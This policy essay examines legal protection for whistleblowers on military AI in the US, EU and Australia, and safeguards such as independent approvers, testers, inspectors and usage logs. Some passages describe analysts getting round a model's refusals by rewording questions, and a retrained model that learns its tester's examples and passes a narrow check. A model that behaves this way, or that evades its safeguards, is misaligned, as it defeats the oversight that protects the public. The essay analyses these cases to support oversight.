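The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work for AI developers can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, to report breaches of the EU's AI Act. Legal protection against retaliation for such reports was due to start on 2 August 2026.

The EU's reporting channel and whistleblower protections don't reach far into military work. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The EU's whistleblower directive leaves national security to the member states and doesn't override their rules on classified information. An engineer in Paris could use the EU channel to report that her company had hidden a general-purpose model's test results from the AI Office. If the French army misused a version built only for the army, she would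 have to rely on French law to report it.

### Australia's general whistleblower law

The Border Force Act was one of several Australian secrecy laws. Australia also has a general law on reporting wrongdoing, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, which is simpler than the American system because it covers civil servants, soldiers and contractors' staff. It also protects reports of conduct that unreasonably endangers someone's health or safety, even if the conduct is legal.

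Its limits are stricter, however. According to the law lecturer Khanh Hoang, whom Petrie quotes, officials must report internally first, except in an emergency. They may go outside only if the response was inadequate, and action by a minister counts as adequate. They may never disclose "intelligence information" publicly. The Act also does not treat an intelligence agency's proper performance of its functions as wrongdoing, which has much the same effect as California's exclusion of lawful federal activity. An American intelligence employee can take classified information to a congressional committee, but an Australian could go to prison for taking it to a member of parliament.

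David McBride, an Australian army lawyer, complained internally about how commanders were treating special forces soldiers in Afghanistan. He then gave classified documents to journalists, who used them to report alleged unlawful killings by those forces. An official inquiry later found credible information about 39 such killings. McBride wanted to argue that his oath gave him a duty to act in the public interest, even against orders. The judge ruled that a soldier has no such duty, and McBride pleaded guilty. In May 2024 he was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison.

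His case is an awkward example of whistleblowing, because he had complained that commanders were investigating soldiers too zealously. But the ruling applies equally to someone with a better reason, and it leaves a soldier with only one of the two duties that make up dual loyalty.

### When the harmful use is lawful

Some of these laws protect a report of serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. Others protect only reports of violations, or exclude reports about lawful government actions.

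| Law | May the conduct be lawful? | Main limit for secret work |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence staff and contractors | Yes, if it is dangerous or an abuse of authority | Disagreement over policy doesn't count |
| US soldiers | Yes, on the same grounds | The communication must be lawful |
| US defence contractors' staff | Yes, on the same grounds | Work for intelligence agencies is excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Only for catastrophic risks | Lawful federal activity is excluded |
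| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes, if it is dangerous | The disclosure must be lawful |
| EU rules | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU law | Military systems are excluded |
| Australia's 2013 Act | Yes, if it is unreasonably dangerous | Intelligence agencies' proper functions are excluded |

This matters a great deal under an "any lawful use" contract, because the worst uses may be legal. Suppose an agency does what Amodei feared and uses a model to identify everyone who attended a protest from purchased location records. Its lawyers have approved this, and no court has considered it. The programme harms people's privacy and freedom to protest, but probably poses no danger to public health or safety in the usual sense. A researcher who thinks it is wrong has a difference of opinion over policy, which the intelligence law doesn't protect.

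A disagreement over policy can still qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service, if the researcher has a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality. She doesn't have to be right or agree with the agency's lawyers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. An employee who had told an intelligence committee in 2012 that the programme was illegal would have had a reasonable case. Snowden instead gave classified documents to journalists, which no American whistleblower law protects.

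It is therefore safer for a researcher to put her complaint in legal terms, if she honestly can, and say "this list may breach the First Amendment" rather than "this list is wrong". She can also cite a broken regulation, including the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. But the department can rewrite its directives, so a use that violates one now may later be permitted. If an agency has broken only a promise in the supplier's contract, it isn't clear that she could report this as a violation of law.

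### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to punish some leaks. An enemy who learns that a targeting model can't recognise a launcher under a particular kind of netting will use that netting to hide its launchers. An engineer who leaks may also be mistaken about what she saw. A strike that looks like the result of a model's guess may have followed a tip from an informant whose existence she isn't cleared to know about. If she publishes the target list to show that it was arbitrary, she could get the informant killed.

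Another argument against letting people publish secrets whenever they think it is right is that thousands of them have access to systems of this kind. Under such a rule, one person's reckless judgement would be enough to expose a secret.

These arguments are strong against going to the press but much weaker against going to a cleared inspector general or committee. They also give agencies a reason to make those channels work. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) points out that employees who trust the official process are more likely to follow it, while those who don't may stay silent or leak.

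The arguments don't justify keeping everything secret, either. The netting is worth hiding, but an enemy gains little from knowing that a model misidentified 4% of vehicles in tests. An executive order forbids American officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but those officials are also the first to judge whether they have complied. The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed a better rule in 2009. Under its proposal, the general secrecy offence would cover only disclosures that cause real harm, or are likely or intended to, and an agency head or minister could authorise disclosures in the public interest. Australia's 2017 reform adopted part of this proposal, but without a public interest exception.

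### How people who reported have fared

The little data available on intelligence staff is discouraging. In February 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review by the intelligence agencies' own watchdog, which had examined 190 complaints of retaliation at six agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favour once, in a case that took 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints must have been weak, and some were still open, but one success in 190 would still not persuade many people to use the official channels.

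Service members have also waited a long time for investigations into retaliation against them. Congress's auditors found in 2015 that the Department of Defense's inspector general took 526 days on average to complete one, against a target of 180.

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, at first followed the rules. He took his concerns about a wasteful surveillance programme to his superiors and helped an inspector general's inquiry. Later he also talked to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour. By then he had lost his career. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, leaked documents about drone strikes, including figures from one operation in Afghanistan in which nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.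 In American courts, leakers generally can't defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know.

The known cases at AI companies concern ordinary commercial work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. They also describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. A former xAI engineer is suing the company in California, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Publicity saved Kokotajlo's shares, and it also helped Allen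 and McPherson when the inspector general ignored them. A researcher who publicised concerns about a classified programme could go to prison, as Hale did.

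## Which safeguards for patients could protect the public from misuse of AI models?

A researcher who must choose between silence and prison would be better off if someone with authority had already examined the programme. The safeguards for patients suggest who could do this. Separating the people who do the work from the people who judge it would work for AI with almost no changes. Prohibitions, independent testing, inspection and record-keeping could work with changes, some of which need a law. Licensing would not work for most researchers. Placing safety researchers inside a military programme protects the public only if they have powers that OpenAI hasn't said its researchers have.

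### Absolute prohibitions

A ban is useful only if the person who must refuse can recognise the forbidden act. A nurse knows when he is pushing a feeding tube into the nose of a man who has refused food. Government lawyers narrowed the definition of torture after 2001, but anyone in the room could still see that a detainee was choking.

Few uses of AI are as easy to recognise, though helping to make a biological or chemical weapon is probably the clearest case. Biological and chemical weapons are among the few that American statutes restrict, according to *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, and none of these statutes deals with AI. Engineers could also tell from a weapon's design that it chooses and attacks people with no human decision. But no law stops the Department of Defense from using such a weapon, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth in July.

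A rule that a human must approve each attack is easy to satisfy without careful review. Israeli personnel spent less than a minute on each target that a system called Lavender generated, and described their own role as "a stamp of approval", according to Tech Policy Press. Surveillance is even harder to define, because the US government has long used the word only for collecting data and not for searching it afterwards. OpenAI's contract forbids only "deliberate" tracking. The US military's special operations command once bought location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the command obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, and it could say that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

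Psychologists also had trouble with vague limits. Hoffman concluded that the American Psychological Association had kept its limits "loose and high-level", as quoted in The Psychologist, whereas the British Psychological Society had given examples of specific techniques in its February 2005 statement.

Turner (2026), in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, tried to write limits for AI that are this specific. His rule on force requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgement about each attack. A system that produces targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them breaks the rule even if somebody approves every one. Shooting down incoming missiles is exempt. His rule on profiling bans using the model to draw up profiles or risk scores from bulk data, whether intercepted or bought, about people who are not already under individual investigation. These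 rules would cover Lavender and the prayer app, but an engineer at the company usually can't see whether the customer is following them.

Banning some of the researcher's own acts, as well as the customer's uses, would therefore help. A doctor can refuse to certify a prisoner fit for punishment without knowing what the prison governor has planned. Similarly, a researcher could refuse to train a model to answer requests she has found it should decline, to approve a model for a use she hasn't tested, or to disable the records of how people use it. She would always know when she was being asked to do one of these things, whatever her security clearance.

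A computing society could adopt such a list of prohibitions without anyone's permission, but doctors needed the backing of an employer or an association before such a ban protected anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind employees represented by a union want similar backing, through an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. A medical prohibition, in its changed form, carries over to AI research if researchers have that right, but otherwise they are in much the same position as the Navy nurse.

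### Separating those who adapt from those who approve

Separating roles is the easiest safeguard to transfer from medicine to AI. Mitchell and Jessen judged whether men they had interrogated were fit for more interrogation, and an engineer who approves her own retrained model has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. The disputed OpenAI contract document lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" as a single item for the company to deliver, according to The Intercept. This is normal up to a point, because engineers have to test as they work, but it becomes risky when a team with a deadline and a target score also decides whether the model is ready.

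Suppose the engineer who retrained a model to refuse fewer targeting questions checks it on the 30 questions she started with and finds no problem. She then hands it to an approver who doesn't report to her manager. The approver tries it on 100 new questions that it ought to refuse, and it answers 20, because it had learned to recognise the engineer's examples rather than the kind of request they represented. The approver sends it back. When it passes, the approver clears it for one named use, such as translating captured manuals, and any other use needs a new approval.

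Companies should copy the separate authority that protects patients, but not the separate records. A prison clinic's records must not reach the interrogators, whereas the person who approves an AI model needs to know everything the engineer knows, including about the training runs that went wrong.

It is less obvious who should employ the approver. CETaS (2024), a British research centre on security and technology, found no clear consensus on who should carry out which checks when national security bodies use outside suppliers' AI. The company knows the model and the agency knows its purpose, but both want the sale to go ahead. The company could approve how the model behaves, and the agency could approve how its staff will use it. They would have to write down who checks what, or they could repeat the mistake of the CIA's lawyers and doctors, who each relied on the other's approval.

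Separation will cause some delay, and a small supplier may not have two people with the right clearance. The engineer could also use it as an excuse, saying that safety was the approver's job, but she still has to report any fault she knows about.

### Independent testers

Prison doctors gained some independence when health ministries took over their pay. The Pentagon has had a rough equivalent for weapons since 1983, when Congress created an office of operational testing so that the armed services would not be the only judges of equipment they wanted to buy. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The Pentagon halved this office in 2025, just before it signed its contracts with the four AI developers.

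The department has disclosed little about the testing it does instead. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how officials had vetted the four companies' models, a defence official referred to "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thought officials owed the public more than that. The journalist Patrick Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the military's version of ChatGPT won approval for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. But security tests mainly show whether a system leaks data or lets intruders in, so a model could pass them and still mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher.

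Testing a model's accuracy takes a lot of work. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 test cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To show an error rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they need about 3,000 such cases. Each case must resemble real use and have a known right answer. For targeting, this requires classified material and an expert to check it. A smaller office can do less of this testing, and the developers release new versions every few months.

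Independent testers also need access to the models. Shanahan said the government could do much more if it had a model's weights, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. Without the weights, testers can only ask the model questions and study its answers. Toh and Mullins argue more generally that the military has limited capacity to oversee these models because it mostly rents them. Companies have good reasons to guard their weights, since a thief could copy a model that was very expensive to train. Testers could instead work on the company's premises, much as auditors examine a firm's books at its offices.

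The main argument against thorough testing is that it slows deployment. Hegseth's January memo, which Tillipman quotes, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is reasonable for a tool that fills in travel forms, and it could be right for missile defence during an invasion. It is much harder to accept for a system that proposes people as targets when there is no emergency.

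Independent examination, a safeguard for patients, could also protect the public from misuse of AI models if testers can examine the exact version the agency will use and report bad results to someone other than the agency. Paying testers separately isn't enough, because Steve Biko's doctors deferred to the police even though the police didn't pay them. Testers should therefore also rotate between programmes before they start to see each one as the agency does.

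### Licensing

Licensing in AI can mean licensing researchers or licensing the development of models, and the second idea is better known. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of models above a certain level of ability and be able to withdraw the licence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a similar system that September. Critics objected that large companies could bear the cost more easily than their smaller rivals and would probably help to write the rules. A government that is also a customer would have another way to punish a company for refusing military work, because it could withdraw the company's licence.

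Others have proposed licensing individuals. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, suggested in 2019 that governments should license the developers of high-risk AI. He thought it odd that states license professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgement.

Attempts to license software engineers have had little success. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing the following year because it thought it was premature and would not make software more reliable. A national exam opened in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the examiners decided to drop it. Employers didn't require the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one.

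Licensing would work even less well for AI researchers. Their field has no agreed body of knowledge to test them on, and much of what people learned three years ago is out of date. A licensing body would also struggle to judge a complaint about classified work, because the complainant could offer hardly any evidence. New York's authorities decided that Leso's work at Guantánamo wasn't psychology, and an AI board could just as easily decide that writing a model's instructions for a military customer isn't AI research. If the board was too strict, an army could give the job to unlicensed soldiers.

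Licensing the whole field therefore fails, but a much narrower licence for the approvers described above might work. The law would bar agencies from using an adapted model for targeting or surveillance until a licensed approver had signed its test report, much as an engineer signs the plans for a bridge. Few people would need the licence, their task would be clear, and a board with a few security-cleared members could check the report against the tests. An approver under pressure from a general could truthfully say that a false signature would end her career. The board would need to be independent of the defence secretary, or the licence would become a second kind of security clearance.

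### Professional presence

OpenAI's promise to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" resembles the American Psychological Association's claim that psychologists would keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective. According to Truthout, members of the association's 2005 task force learned on their first day that the military's procedures for psychologists at Guantánamo already used that phrase. Common Dreams (2012), also critical of the association, adds that several task force members had worked in chains of command where abuse had reportedly occurred. So the association was largely repeating the military's description of the job, and the association's members mistook this for a finding about how well the job protected detainees.

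The evidence contradicted the association's claim. Scoop's *How the Pentagon’s Inspector General Report Contradicts What the APA Has Said*, a critics' briefing, argued this using a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. Democracy Now! noted at the time that the task force had told psychologists to report torture to "appropriate authorities". For an army psychologist at Guantánamo, the obvious authorities were the commanders who had asked for the harsher methods.

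OpenAI's researchers are better placed than the psychologists in some ways. The company, rather than the military, pays them. OpenAI also runs the filters, so it can block a type of request for every user at once, which no psychologist could do. It said it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". But the psychologists could see the detainee, whereas a researcher may see only a list of coordinates. OpenAI also earns money from the customer whose use of the models its staff would have to question.

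Altman told his staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman. He also said that Hegseth would have the final authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, The Intercept reported. An engineer in California shouldn't run a battle, but if the researchers can't influence operations, their presence gives the public no reason to trust those operations.

A professional placed in a programme needs three powers to be a check on it:

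- **To see.** She can read the requests and answers, and find out where the data came from, what it was for and what people did with the result.
- **To stop.** She can suspend a particular use until someone reviews it. This power belongs mainly before a model enters service, because a remote researcher who switches it off during an attack could get people killed.
- **To report outside.** She can take a concern to a cleared person who answers neither to the customer nor to the company's sales staff, and she doesn't need permission.

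The people in the medical cases had different combinations of these powers:

| Who | See | Stop | Report outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation team at Guantánamo | Interrogations and detainees' files | No, they could only advise | In practice, mostly to the same commanders |
| CIA medical officers | Interrogation sessions | Yes, if a session endangered the detainee | In practice, mostly within the CIA |
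| Michael Gelles | Information about al-Qahtani's treatment | No | Yes, through a separate chain of command |
| OpenAI's placed researchers | Not public | OpenAI has announced no such power | OpenAI has announced no such route |

The CIA's medical officers could see what was happening and stop it, yet they did little to restrain the programme. Gelles had no power to stop anything, but his objection reached someone senior enough to make Rumsfeld reconsider. These are only a few cases, and Gelles was lucky in his superiors, but they suggest that being able to report outside the organisation matters most, because a professional who can only object internally depends on the people she is objecting to.

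Such a route may be hard to find in the Pentagon now. A former official who worked on military AI asked in The Intercept whether even a one-star general could report a serious misuse of OpenAI's models without Hegseth reassigning him. A researcher working for a contractor would have less standing than a general.

OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing any operation by publishing whether its researchers can read flagged requests, whether they can suspend a use, and whom they may tell. The contract's redacted "System Oversight" section may give them all three powers. Judging by what is public, the presence of professionals fails as a safeguard and mainly provides reassurance. It could carry over from medicine to AI if the researchers had these powers and the public knew it.

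### Turner's review body

Turner's plan, which he wrote for Google and later published for any company to use, would give a group of insiders part of what OpenAI's researchers seem to lack. The company's chief scientist would appoint all seven members of the review body. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that supply governments. The seventh would come from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. Two or three would hold top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries of secret work.

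A contract that might involve targeting or profiling would go through these steps:

1. The body receives the full documents before the company signs. It has ten working days to review them and can take ten more. If it raises no objection in that time, the contract can go ahead.
2. If it finds that the contract breaks the company's rules, it tells the chief scientist within two working days. The chief scientist then has two working days to overrule the finding or send it to the chief executive.
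3. The chief executive can also overrule it. Whoever does so must explain the decision to the body in writing.
4. If a majority of the body still disagrees, it records this. Six of the seven members can send the dispute to a committee of the company's board, and five are enough if it concerns targeting.
5. Once a year, everyone who works on the relevant AI learns how many times the leadership overruled the body, but not which contracts were involved or why.

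The case therefore reaches the chief executive within 24 working days. The body can't block a contract. Its only veto is over the monitoring of sensitive uses, which nobody may weaken without its approval. Where the rules apply, the company must also keep the technical ability to suspend a customer within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a breach. The chief scientist and the chief executive would decide whether to suspend the customer.

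The company could abolish the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. Turner included this because Google had dropped its 2018 ban on weapons work so easily. An engineer could also ask whether her project complies, and if the leadership had overruled a finding against it, the company could not make her keep working on it. She could use this right without knowing anything about the targets. The right comes close to the recusal that the Defense Health Board wanted for military doctors and nurses, and it gives a refusal the institutional support that the Navy nurse lacked.

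The membership is also an improvement on that of the psychologists' task force, where six of the nine voting members had military or intelligence ties. Here only two of seven would come from the teams that supply governments, and they would stand aside from their own teams' contracts. But all seven could be employees with shares in the company, since even the member from another field doesn't have to come from outside it.

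The plan depends heavily on the chief scientist, who can also remove members if he explains why. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind, but Dean had left Google by August. If a chief scientist leaves, his powers would pass to the body's chair, whom he would have picked.

Disclosure inside the company may not achieve much either. Google signed despite its staff's letter in April, and an annual report of "three findings overruled" would give staff less to be angry about. Congress and the public would not receive even that number.

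The plan also protects the company in a way that could hurt victims. One of its lawyers would attend every discussion so that the records count as confidential legal advice. The company could then show them to a court when they helped its defence and withhold them from a family suing over a strike. A court might not accept this for every document, since a lawyer's presence doesn't make every conversation legal advice. Al-Qahtani's medical records, by contrast, helped an official conclude that his treatment was torture.

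The workload also looks heavy. Seven members who each give the minimum of a fifth of their time equal 1.4 full-time people, with at least four staff to support them. They would have to assess every agency and user under a contract separately, and the Department of Defense has many of both. If they fell behind, a doubtful contract could go through because the deadline had passed.

Turner expected to bargain, and he included some provisions that he was willing to lose, such as the appeal to the board. He accepts that the Pentagon would probably have rejected the rest as well. Since the September ruling against Anthropic, a supplier also has to worry that the ability to suspend a customer could count as a supply-chain risk. A company could still use the body to decide which contracts to turn down. The body is a good internal check, but somebody outside the company would have to oversee it.

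### Outside inspection

Prison inspectors need to be able to visit every site and talk privately with detainees. An inspector of military or intelligence AI can't interview the people under surveillance or near a target, so they would instead talk privately with the engineers and analysts, read the usage records and put test questions to the deployed model.

Britain has inspectors with some of these powers. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has staff who examine the intelligence agencies' surveillance records, and the law requires the agencies to help them. In 2019 they examined how MI5, the domestic security agency, stored intercepted data, and the commissioner called its handling "undoubtedly unlawful". Cleared outsiders can therefore examine secret work and publish a conclusion without exposing sources. But the inspection came after MI5 admitted the problem, which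 some of its staff had known about for a long time.

The Pentagon's closest equivalent is its inspector general. The defence secretary can halt the inspector general's investigations into intelligence or sensitive operational plans if he decides national security requires it, although Congress must be told within 30 days. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone. An engineer deciding whether to report misuse might reasonably worry that the inspector general who receives her report could be dismissed too.

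Congress can also inspect, but it has had trouble getting even the contracts. In a letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms agreed with the eight companies on classified networks, including any changes proposed during negotiations. She wrote that the department had given Congress no meaningful detail about safeguards or testing, despite earlier requests. When the department announced the agreements, it had offered only the number of users as evidence of success.

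An inspector would start with several of the same questions she asked. She asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checks that the resulting information is accurate, whether it analyses bulk data about Americans, and how it tests one company's model against another's. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. But a senator can't compel a reply without a committee subpoena, which requires a majority or a willing chair.

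Outsiders can see even less. The government database that records OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command requires an account, which Poulson thinks is partly why nobody noticed the contract. The legal reasoning behind some programmes is also secret. Tech Policy Press points out that the executive branch has never published its explanation of how buying Americans' data complies with the Constitution, and that no independent court has ruled on it. An inspector who could read the contract but not that explanation wouldn't know what the government thinks "lawful" means.

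Inspection would also work for AI models if a law gave inspectors with security clearance access to the model, the records and the legal opinions, and stopped the defence secretary from shutting them out. Inspections would not need to slow any operation, because inspectors can do most of their work before a model enters service or after people have used it.

### Usage logs

A log of how people use an AI model is the closest equivalent to a medical record. Like the clinicians' notes at Guantánamo, it can preserve evidence that nobody understood or wanted to act on at the time.

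As well as requests and answers, the log should record the version of the model, the user, the source of the data, the stated purpose and what a person then decided. An investigator could then reconstruct the strike in the earlier example, in which analysts got round a model's refusals by rewording their questions. The log would show the refusal, the new wording a minute later and the name added to the target list.

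Logs can also show whether human approval involves real scrutiny. If one officer approved 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, he spent an average of at most two minutes on each. Turner's plan has reviewers consider the time per decision and the number of recommendations per reviewer, but it sets no fixed limits because some targets are much simpler than others.

An agency that controls the log of its AI use can destroy it. In 2005, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, including recordings of Abu Zubaydah. Senate staff could piece together much of what happened because the CIA had kept its cables and emails. An AI log therefore needs a copy outside the unit that uses the model. Engineers can also make tampering visible by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes or deletes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An inspector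 must hold some of the codes separately, because otherwise the agency could recalculate them all.

An enemy who stole a copy of a targeting log would learn whom the military was looking for, and a stolen surveillance log would expose the private lives of people who may have done nothing wrong. Inspectors should read such logs on secure premises and not take them away. Deleting the logs after a month would protect privacy but destroy the evidence about a strike that nobody questioned until the following year.

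For models in the cloud, a company can keep logs itself if the customer agrees. On a sealed government network, the company depends on the agency for logs. Turner would allow a model on a sealed network only if the task was unrelated to targeting or profiling and engineers had first removed abilities the task didn't need. The Pentagon does its most sensitive work on such networks, so a company that followed this rule would give up much of the Pentagon's business.

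Logs of how an AI model is used can protect the public as medical records protect patients, if someone independent can read them. An outside doctor can also check a medical record against the patient's body, but surveillance may leave nothing to check a log against. If an analyst lies about where phone records came from, the log entry will look orderly but be misleading.

### Who could adopt them

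Companies could introduce some of these safeguards themselves, but others would have little force without a statute.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibitions | Carries over if it also names the researcher's own acts | A profession or company; a statute to bind every supplier |
| Role separation | Carries over | A company or an agency |
| Independent testers | Carries over if they have access and can report bad results | A company in part; a statute to protect government testers |
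| Licensing | Fails for the whole field, might work for approvers | A statute |
| Professional presence | Fails without powers to see, stop and report outside | A company with the customer's consent; a statute for reporting secrets outside |
| Outside inspection | Carries over if inspectors have a right of access | A statute |
| Usage logs | Carries over if someone independent can read them | A company in the cloud; a statute on government networks |

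A contract is a poor substitute for a statute. How far a company can restrict the government's use of its AI depends on how the government buys it, the type of contract and the negotiated terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Tillipman explains that many of the AI deals seem to fall outside the standard procurement rules, so a company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. Even under the standard rules, it usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. It could end the contract, but the misuse would already have happened. The Washington Post reported that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it during the Iran campaign.

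In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded from the published wording of OpenAI's contract that the company is probably wrong to think the contract locks in today's laws. OpenAI's filters can block a request before anyone acts on the answer, but outsiders don't know what happens if a filter blocks a use the contract permits as lawful. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests he would want the filter removed.

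Competition weakens any safeguard a company adopts alone. Altman told his staff to expect at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A statute that applied to every supplier would remove that rival's advantage. It would also answer the objection that unelected executives shouldn't set the rules of war. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI programme, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and the limits on a military's use of AI are ultimately the state's responsibility.

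Congress could pass a weak law or none. Until it acts, a company can keep the people who give approvals separate from its engineers, let staff decline work on contracts that its own reviewers have rejected, and publish what its placed researchers are able to do. Only the last of these might need the Pentagon's agreement.
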